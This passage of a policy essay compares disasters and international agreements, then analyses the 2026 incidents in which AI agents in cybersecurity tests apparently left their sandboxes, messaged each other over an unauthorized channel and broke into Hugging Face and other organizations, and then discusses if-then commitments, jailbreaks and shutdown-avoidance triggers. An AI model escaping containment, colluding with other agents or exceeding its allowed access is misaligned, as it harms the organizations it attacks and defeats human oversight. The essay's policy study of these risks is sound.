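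The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the early-warning convention was based on the IAEA's reporting guidelines, which Soviet experts had helped to draft. The two conventions took seven and a half years if counted from Three Mile Island instead of Chernobyl.

They also required very little. A state had to tell others about an accident that might affect them and cooperate in providing help. IAEA's *Nuclear safety conventions* lists a separate agreement on the safety of the reactors themselves, which states did not adopt until 1994. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nuclear Compensation Convention Takes Effect* (2015) describes an agreement on compensating victims, which states adopted in 1997. It took effect only in 2015 because it needed ratification by at least five countries with a large combined nuclear capacity.

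This is the most informative comparison among the cases, because the same agency handled all three subjects and Chernobyl had made each of them more urgent. Agreements that would place a greater burden on members took longer. Members agreed on notification five months after the accident, on reactor safety after eight years, and on compensation after 11 years. The compensation agreement took effect 29 years after the accident.

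The ozone negotiators started from an unusually strong position. In March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, states had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut ozone-depleting substances. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added a partial cut that members could tighten later, and they have since eliminated about 98 per cent of these substances compared with 1990. The Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, supported a strong treaty, and so did the chemical industry once it expected to profit from substitutes.

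SARS, a new respiratory disease, killed more than 770 people in 2002–2004. The outbreak pushed WHO members to finish a slow revision of the International Health Regulations that they had requested in 1995. The revised regulations of 2005 are legally binding and require states to report outbreaks that could become international emergencies. But they have no means of enforcement, and most states missed the 2012 deadline for building the required disease surveillance.

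The consequences of that failure became clear when Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people. Critics blamed the WHO for declaring an emergency too late. The WHO set up a stronger emergency programme, but its member states did not negotiate a new treaty.

COVID-19 killed millions, yet states did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021. They adopted one in May 2025, without the United States. The agreement cannot force a government to do anything, and negotiators left the most contested subject, how countries share pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. Poorer countries could offer samples in exchange for vaccines, but they had just watched richer countries buy up most of the early doses.

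The worst of these disasters led to the slowest agreement, while the ozone hole had caused no deaths that a doctor could attribute to it. Six cases are too few to show that greater harm slows agreement, but they do not support the hope that a terrible enough event will make governments cooperate.

### Agreements that came before a disaster

States have sometimes agreed to restrict a technology or activity before it caused a disaster. In 1959 twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets members inspect each other's stations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1995 states adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A few such weapons existed at the time, but no army had used them widely in war.

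None of these agreements required a catastrophe in the field it covered, though earlier events had given some warning. An American nuclear test high above the Pacific in 1962 damaged several satellites, and negotiators in the space talks remembered the Cuban missile crisis.

Countries had to give up little in all three cases, which seems to have helped. Antarctica had little military value, and the treaty set aside existing territorial claims without requiring any country to give one up. The Outer Space Treaty did not restrict spy satellites or the missiles both superpowers already had, which could deliver warheads more reliably than a satellite could. The Soviet Union later deployed a weapon that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circuit, and the American government accepted that this did not break the treaty. The laser protocol allows lasers for aiming and measuring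 distance, even if they sometimes blind a soldier by accident.

Each negotiation also built on existing cooperation or an existing institution. The twelve Antarctic countries had just worked together in Antarctica during an international year of scientific research, the United Nations had a committee on outer space, and the laser protocol was added to a 1980 weapons convention. That convention had a review conference due in the autumn of 1995, so campaigners knew years ahead when governments would be able to act. A scheduled meeting can open a policy window, and it is much easier to prepare for than an accident.

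Some early weapons bans failed. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 aircraft looked more promising, and several great powers refused to renew the ban. States broke another 1899 declaration, against shells that spread poison gas, during the First World War. States may be more willing to give up a weapon when it is nearly useless than to keep that promise once it works.

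For AI, this suggests starting with duties that would burden states little, such as reporting serious accidents to each other, rather than with a limit on the most capable systems, which would burden them far more.

### Do five conditions explain the pattern?

AI governance researchers compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and proposed five conditions that make a warning shot more likely to lead to an international agreement. Any rating of the cases would be open to dispute, so the table gives only the broad pattern.

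| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disputed |
| Cross-border harm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political alignment | Little reason to negotiate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Available solutions | Mostly domestic | Yes | Yes | Partly |

There is good evidence that having an institution in place before a crisis helps, mainly from the IAEA's part in the response to Chernobyl. But the WHO had decades of experience and nearly universal membership when COVID-19 arrived, and the international response still fell short, so having an institution clearly isn't enough.

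Knowing exactly what caused a harm is less important for reaching an agreement than it seems. When states signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and decisive results from research flights came out about two weeks later. The negotiators relied on the wider theory that the gases they were restricting destroy ozone, which had considerable support by then. Attribution probably matters more when it also assigns blame. China had reason to resist an inquiry into the origin of COVID-19, whereas restricting refrigerants did not require accusing any particular government.

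Three Mile Island led to no treaty and Chernobyl led to two because only Chernobyl harmed other countries. Such harm isn't necessary for every agreement, since the Antarctic and laser agreements were made before any had occurred.

Political alignment is the weakest explanation of the five. If the evidence that governments were aligned is that they signed, the condition only restates the result. A better measure is how much an agreement's most powerful members would have to give up, because people can estimate this in advance, for example from the number of weapons already deployed or the profits at stake. DuPont's interest in substitutes was visible before the Montreal Protocol, and Antarctica's low military value was visible before the Antarctic Treaty.

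There is also strong evidence that new institutions form more readily when a solution is available, whether that is a drafted text or a technology. A draft treaty text helped after Chernobyl, while protecting the ozone layer also required substitutes for the harmful chemicals. Diplomats can write a text in advance with fairly few resources, but a missing technology, such as a reliable way to verify what a rival's AI developers are doing, may take years of research with or without a crisis.

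Four cases are too few to establish how much each condition matters, since five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. The researchers also chose well-documented cases whose outcomes they knew, and they acknowledge that their conditions overlap. Adding Fukushima would complicate the analysis. The 2011 accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA still existed, but states agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Political alignment may have been missing, or the conventions of 1986 may have already dealt with the easiest problems.

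Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied national policy in a larger sample in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. The sample was 85 countries that had scored their own progress on 22 disaster-reduction activities from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the change in scores from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015 with the number and severity of floods, storms and other events in the earlier period, relative to each country's own history.

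About three quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters did not report more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, and it remained so when Nohrstedt and colleagues changed the historical baseline or controlled for income and starting scores.

Self-assessments can mislead, because a government may grade itself more harshly after a flood has exposed its failures, which would hide real improvement. Averages can also conceal a few cases where a disaster mattered a great deal. Even so, this evidence is the best available check on the famous examples, and it suggests that they are unrepresentative because people forget the many disasters that did not lead to reform.

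The release of ChatGPT partly tests whether the five conditions apply to AI. It helped bring about national testing institutes and changes to the European Union's AI Act, even though no disaster had occurred. But the international summit at Bletchley Park a year later produced only a non-binding declaration. Governments could set up institutes on their own, but no international AI body had the standing or the draft treaties that the IAEA had in 1986.

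### A crisis may bring the wrong measure

A proposal that is ready when a disaster happens has an advantage, even if it does not address the cause. Chernobyl exploded because of a dangerous reactor design and serious operating failures. The first two conventions adopted afterward covered what states should do after an accident, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had guidelines on that subject. Even the notification rule might not have prevented the Soviet delay in reporting the accident. The Los Angeles Times reported that the head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realize that contamination would cross the border.

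Fear can also turn people against the wrong thing. According to a United Nations document, utilities around the world ordered eight nuclear plants in 1979 and cancelled 14 earlier orders, and the Three Mile Island accident was one important reason. Where coal replaced the cancelled plants, the reaction probably did more harm than the accident.

Preparing for one danger can leave a country less prepared for another. American spending on preparedness rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but most of the increase went to a grant programme for fire departments that was largely meant for terrorism. Excluding those grants, federal preparedness spending in Healy and Malhotra's data fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 one. They attribute the fall to the new priority on terrorism. By the time Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in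 2005, the country had become less prepared for floods, though the missing money might not have saved the city.

Advocates of AI safety face the same temptation. Someone who has spent years drafting a licensing law will want to present it as the answer to the next AI accident, whether the cause was a rogue system, a careless company or a criminal with a stolen model. Having several drafts for different kinds of failure reduces this risk, though each one takes work and may never be used.

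An investigation helps people choose between them, but public attention fades while it is under way. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island reported about seven months after the accident, soon enough for the regulator and the industry to act on its findings.

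## What followed when AI agents attacked real systems in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. Writers on AI risk had long expected that an event like this might serve as a warning shot. By early December governments had had more than four months to respond, long enough for a first check on that expectation.

### The incidents

OpenAI was running the agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation designed to make its models attempt advanced attacks. Between 11 and 13 July, they left the closed test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

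Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their agents had also hacked companies, after mistakes gave the agents internet access during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cases went back to April. Google disclosed a breach by its own model too. An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody has reported a death or an injury from any of these incidents.

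Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, points out that the unauthorized messages between agents had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but the company did not understand their significance until a security alert in July led it to look further. For about two months, the messages were a near miss that no outsider could have acted on. Csernatoni adds that public institutions can investigate such events only as far as the companies choose to share their data.

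### From the first bills to the White House accord

Members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on advanced AI on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the Homeland Security Department to order a shutdown. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan led the broader bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

The FRONTIER Act's main requirements vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation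 In The New Congress* (2026). It would therefore supply two components of governance capacity, detection and legal authority.

The reference to internal use matters because the Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Even so, a break-in at one company would probably not count as an imminent catastrophe. Audits and incident reports would have been more useful here than the emergency power, especially if an inspector had learned about the May messages from them.

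The bill's most disputed clause, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would stop states from placing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state rules for three years. Some safety advocates and Democrats dislike the clause because it would replace existing state laws with a federal law that might be weaker.

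For several weeks after the bills appeared, neither party's leaders united behind one. Activity surged again in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that new bipartisan efforts began within about a week and that the warnings revived interest in existing bills.

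After the July attacks, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could wreak havoc on computer infrastructure. They asked for a vote on their bill to set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. They had introduced the bill in September 2025, and the attacks strengthened their argument for it.

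The people who controlled the legislative timetable were not persuaded. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Senate Republican leader John Thune was working on an AI bill with a Democrat but did not know whether it would gain support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the responsible committee, opposed any federal law that replaced state rules with a weak standard.

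Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the six-week recess, which would end after the election. On 16 September, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the window for action before the election as "essentially shut". A day later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

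A bill about electricity prices did much better. On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which tells state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) says that Senate Democrats then blocked it, as the 57–43 vote fell short of the 60 votes most bills need to get through the Senate. The House could evidently move quickly on an AI-related problem when voters saw it on their electricity bills and the remedy required little of anyone.

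States could act without waiting for the federal government. California added AI laws in September, and Illinois already had an audit law. State attorneys general can also bring cases against companies under existing state law. But no state can negotiate a treaty, and a developer based elsewhere may dispute the state's authority over it.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The commitment to outside audits resembles part of the FRONTIER Act, but the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment. Csernatoni worries that the industry's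 calls for restraint could become performative, and an accord without penalties does little to ease that worry. Still, Trump had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, so the signing suggests he felt some pressure to respond.

### What the midterm elections can tell us

In early October most American voters thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough and wanted new regulations, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report majorities of 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI.

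The evidence for that mandate is an NBC News exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, a total of 56 per cent. Both Lau and colleagues and Crowell & Moring say the same poll asked about "AI and data centers". If the question combined the two, the results would not distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of rogue agents.

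Data centres were an election issue well before any agent attacked Hugging Face. After the November 2025 state elections, Fortune (2025) reported that critics of data centres had the advantage with voters. In May 2026, a Gallup survey found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. NBC's exit poll put opposition at 76 per cent. Even if both polls used the same question, the incidents could account for at most about six points of that opposition, and the campaign probably explains some of those.

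Data centres were a prominent issue in the midterm campaign. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) gives NPR's estimate that candidates and outside groups had spent over $45 million since January on advertisements mentioning them. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg polling in which opposition rose from 49 per cent early in the year to 61 per cent in the summer. It also lists local complaints about noise, property values, water and energy use, none of which depends on believing that AI could escape human control.

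Opposition to data centres may also reflect wider fears. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls them "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future", including resentment of technology billionaires. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. This correlation does not show which attitude came first, since people who dislike a nearby building site may come to dislike AI as well.

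Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, especially since Republicans in Congress leaned towards the booster side on data centres.

Newsweek found that the two parties' lawmakers had similar average scores on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on a scale from 1 to 5 and Democrats 1.97. If candidates in most races held similar views on safety, the election results cannot show how much voters cared about it. The similarity is still encouraging for a future safety bill, which would need votes from both parties.

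### What the outgoing Congress did

The old Congress still had weeks left after the election, but it spent them mostly on other subjects.

| Measure | Purpose | Latest known status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders for advanced AI | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it (1 December) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Power to order a shutdown | In committee (26 November) |
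| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal testing of advanced AI | Sponsors still seeking a vote (15 September) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced AI development until a safety agency exists | Pending (18 November) |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Data centres' share of grid costs | Passed the House; blocked in the Senate |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Faster permits for energy and other projects | Passed both houses; awaiting signature (3 December) |
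| Three chip-export bills | Tighter limits on sales to China | Cleared for the annual defence bill, which has not passed (4 December) |

The permitting act was the largest of these measures to pass both houses. The House approved it by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December, within a month of an election in which voters turned against data centres, and 46 Democrats voted for it. KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026) reports that it would speed up approvals on federal land for projects that include data centres. Crowell & Moring adds that the bill directs the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from data centres' costs. HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) reports that some progressives wanted to hold out for changes until Democrats took over in January.

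The chip bills show that Congress could move fast on AI in the right conditions. The trigger was a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that five weeks later the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the three bills to the defence package. The bills had been in preparation for months. Congress has also passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so there was a regular bill to attach them to, much as the campaigners against blinding lasers had a scheduled conference.

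The bills were easier to draft than an AI safety law, and the politics were easier too. The new limits would extend export controls that the Commerce Department already runs, whereas the FRONTIER Act would impose duties that no federal agency now enforces. Nvidia, which had the most reason to fight the bills, was suddenly weak, though a year earlier it had led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

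Bipartisan support for the FRONTIER Act meanwhile became less certain. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by 1 December. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress opens on 3 January must be reintroduced.

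### How much of this the incidents caused

Several measures from around the time of the attacks were already under way before them. Illinois's governor signed the audit law on 6 July, five days before the Hugging Face attack began. The European Union's new powers over developers of general-purpose AI began in August, the date set by the AI Act of 2024. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as drawn from the Great American AI Act, the June draft.

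The incidents more likely prompted the measures that name them or address rogue agents directly. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the attacks in their letter. Crowell & Moring links Congress's interest in cybersecurity to the breaches, and lists proposals that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents, or set standards for organizations that use agents. In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction. The caucus can advise Congress on what went wrong, but has no power to inspect a company or stop a model.

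The causes of the other developments are hard to separate. The employees' warnings in September followed two months of disclosures about agents, which may have made people more receptive to the warnings. Anthropic's chief executive also called for slower development that month. The White House accord came after all of these events, so its date cannot show how much the attacks contributed to it. The same is true of the US-China talks on AI, which both governments announced in late September.

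Other causes more easily explain the new state governments. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) says that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict them, by Crowell & Moring's count. Some of the same politicians may later regulate dangerous models, and Democrats won the attorney general's office in five states, including Ohio and Texas. But limiting where companies build data centres doesn't help anyone detect an agent that has left its test environment.

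### Was it an effective warning?

Agents left a closed environment without permission and broke into a real company, and the developer confirmed it. Any list of reportable incidents that a regulator might have written beforehand would have covered this event. Branwen's complaint of circularity therefore does not apply to the event itself, though it does apply to its effect. Results are mixed on the eight conditions for an effective warning.

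| Condition | The 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Likely | Yes, since they happened |
| Timely | Unknown, because the larger danger has not arrived |
| Visceral | No; the victims were mostly organizations, and few people noticed any damage |
| Sudden | Partly; OpenAI's disclosure was sudden, but others followed over weeks |
| Unexpected | Partly; the most active lawmakers were already worried |
| Attributed to AI | Yes; the developers themselves said so |
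| Backlash | Weak, apart from opposition to data centres |
| Response available | Partly; drafts existed, but lawmakers disagreed about state laws |

Writers had more reason to doubt attribution than any other condition, but attributing these incidents was not a problem. Visibility was the condition the incidents met least well, since most of Engagious's participants had to be told about the Hugging Face attack.

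Hawley, Blumenthal, Obernolte and Trahan already had bills or drafts before July, so they needed little persuading. The news also did not convince Johnson or Trump, who could block a bill, that the danger was real. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and policy streams were in place, but the politics stream was not.

The five conditions for an international agreement fit the case about as well. Attribution was clear, the Medicare case crossed a border, and several proposals existed, but there was still no AI counterpart to the IAEA. Political alignment was also missing, because Johnson did not want to give up the lead over China.

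The episode arguably went better than one would expect from history. Nobody died, yet lawmakers introduced two relevant bills within two days and six rival companies signed an accord within ten weeks. Ted Lieu, who wants shutdown powers, won the fourth-highest post among House Democrats in November. Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the far more visible *Exxon Valdez* spill, so four and a half months without a law does not prove failure. Solender lists other large bipartisan laws that followed crises, including a gun safety law in 2022, and some of those also took more than a year.

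The less favourable reading is that the federal government could do little in December that it could not do in June. No new federal law required a developer to report an incident or admit an auditor, and no official had gained the power to stop a dangerous test. The accord added promises, and companies paused some of their own work but decided for themselves when to restart it. The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the two bills introduced straight after OpenAI's disclosure, excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the attack that prompted it.

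This second reading is the better guide to readiness, though the first is right about attention. The incidents may have shortened *D*, the delay before a decision, but *D* had not ended by December and most of *B* had not begun. If the length of task that AI systems can manage kept doubling every four months, it slightly more than doubled between OpenAI's disclosure and early December. The oil spill law took 17 months, a respectable pace for regulating oil tankers, but that may be too slow for AI because the task length would grow about 19-fold in that time.

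The election improved the prospects for a law without making one likely. Democrats will still be four votes short of 60 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

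## If-then commitments and how to choose their triggers

After the attacks of July 2026, American politicians had to argue about how dangerous AI was and what to do about it just when they needed to decide. An if-then commitment moves that argument earlier by setting a promise or rule that if a stated condition holds, named safeguards must be in place or a named activity must stop.

The fullest introduction to the idea is *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea the year before. He is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. This interest is relevant because if-then commitments let companies keep building more capable models until a test gives them a reason to stop.

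### One commitment from start to finish

An if-then commitment has four parts: a trigger, a capability evaluation that can detect it, safeguards that become compulsory, and a fallback in case the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky's main example is about chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those people want to. If a model could give advice as good as a human expert's, anyone with access to the model could get that knowledge.

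The trigger is a model that can guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A model meets this condition if its advice gives such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. A model useful only to professional virologists does not qualify.

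Nobody can run the decisive experiment of giving novices a model and seeing whether they produce a weapon. Evaluators can instead ask novices to do harmless laboratory tasks about as hard as the real ones, with and without the model's help. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model in an online chat, find out where advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into automatic tests. The cheapest test is a set of questions about chemistry and biology.

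Easy tests are informative only when a model fails them. A model that cannot answer textbook questions cannot replace an expert, but one that answers them all may still be a poor adviser in a laboratory. As models improve and pass the easy tests, evaluators have to run expensive ones or guess. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposes a "limit eval" for each trigger, which is the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but since no better test is available, the developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability.

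The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s is a precedent. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. They produced a credible design, so the American government learned, without anyone building a bomb, that secrecy offered it little protection.

Once a model reaches the trigger, Karnofsky's example requires that even determined users reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and that terrorists be very unlikely to obtain its weights. To meet the first requirement, developers can train the model to refuse, use other AI systems to watch for harmful requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. These measures are good enough only if a "red team" tries to defeat them and fails. This was a demanding standard in 2024, when testers could easily "jailbreak" models by finding wording that got round their refusals. Anyone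 who has the weights can undo the refusal training, so a developer could not publish the weights of a model that had reached this trigger.

If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky expects this would usually mean pausing development when tests show the trigger is close. Without this fallback, a company that fell behind on security could carry on.

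### What people who disagree can accept

Suppose testing costs 1 unit and the safeguards cost 50. Someone who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model will reach the trigger expects the commitment to cost 2 units. Someone who puts the chance at 60 per cent expects it to cost 31 and thinks the money well spent. Both can sign the same text today because, as the Carnegie Endowment paper points out, the sceptic expects to pay for little more than tests, while the worried person expects important protections soon.

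If-then commitments also address Branwen's complaint about people who promise to act after a warning shot but will not describe one. Such a commitment requires anyone who asks for more evidence to say what evidence would be enough, before they know whether that standard will suit them.

But people who agree on a trigger may still disagree on the response. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study would have put the existential risk at only about 1 per cent even if evaluators had found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. They might accept such a finding as a trigger for better security but not for halting development.

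Karnofsky accepts that some people will reject if-then commitments altogether. No test can prove that a model lacks a capability, so those who think the danger is huge and close will find the commitments too permissive. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the risks and benefits of a technology in advance.

### Which capabilities deserve a trigger

For triggers, Karnofsky looks for capabilities that might appear fairly soon and could plausibly lead to disaster. They must carry either a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion or a smaller but real likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. The safeguards must also be difficult to put in place, because if a cheap and quick measure would remove the danger, developers should adopt it as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible.

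AI-assisted fraud does not warrant an if-then commitment. Society can wait for early cases before responding, because they would probably lead banks to improve their fraud detection before the losses became enormous. If-then commitments also suit single catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

Karnofsky ends up with six candidates.

| Capability that would be the trigger | Hardest practical test |
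|---|---|
| Guiding a novice to a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless tasks of equal difficulty |
| Raising several mid-level state weapons programmes to the standard of the best experts in 2023 | Moderately skilled staff attempt harmless tasks that normally need top experts |
| Raising a mid-level state's cyber operations to the standard of the best intelligence services | Experts use the model to attack partners who have agreed to it |
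| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws far faster | Security researchers use the model, and evaluators measure how much faster they work |
| Making professional persuasion far cheaper | A randomized trial compares its cost per changed vote with that of older methods |
| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams, or greatly speeding up AI progress | The model does real research tasks, and evaluators track the pace of progress |

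In 2024 Karnofsky thought the case for the two cyber triggers was weaker than the case for some of the others. He noted that the 2017 NotPetya attack cost an estimated $10 billion, but that many years pass without an attack on that scale. The events of 2026 add more evidence that AI has the cyber capabilities behind these triggers than that the damage will be catastrophic. AISI's Zero Energy test was close to the one he proposed, although it used a simulated, undefended network.

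The research trigger shows why vague wording is a problem. One version is a "dramatic acceleration" compared with the pace of AI progress in 2022–2024. METR's 2026 review found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed. People can decide whether that is dramatic according to whether they want to act, and those who don't can hold out for a factor of five. If the trigger had included a number, they would have had to argue about the threshold before seeing the result. Karnofsky says some triggers need specific figures and offers examples that anyone making a commitment can adjust.

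### Compute, capability, incidents and forecasts

A trigger does not have to be a tested capability. Legislators and regulators have used or proposed at least three other kinds of condition.

| Condition | When people can know that it holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training begins | It measures size, which is only loosely related to danger |
| Tested capability | During or after training | Tests can be wrong |
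| An incident | After something has gone wrong | It may come too late |
| Forecast harm | Whenever someone can make a convincing case | People dispute forecasts |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls it "sort of the best thing we have" for judging which models might be dangerous. His organization, the Future of Life Institute, campaigned for SB 1047. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill from the 2023–2024 session, instead covered data centres able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, a data centre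 of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The law firm Cravath warns that compute thresholds may not last, because developers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, and a model that has it would fall well below a threshold set at 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold every year would help, but would also apply it to more small developers. Compute is therefore better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which ones are dangerous.

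The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, mainly uses capability as its trigger. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no compute figure. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill also restricts advanced systems that meet "certain technical requirements", but the article doesn't specify them.

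Small differences in wording matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the ban as covering a system that "exceeds" human ability, but the summary also covers one that matches it. Under the summary's definition, but not the article's, a company trying to build an AI that works as well as a good human researcher would be committing a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

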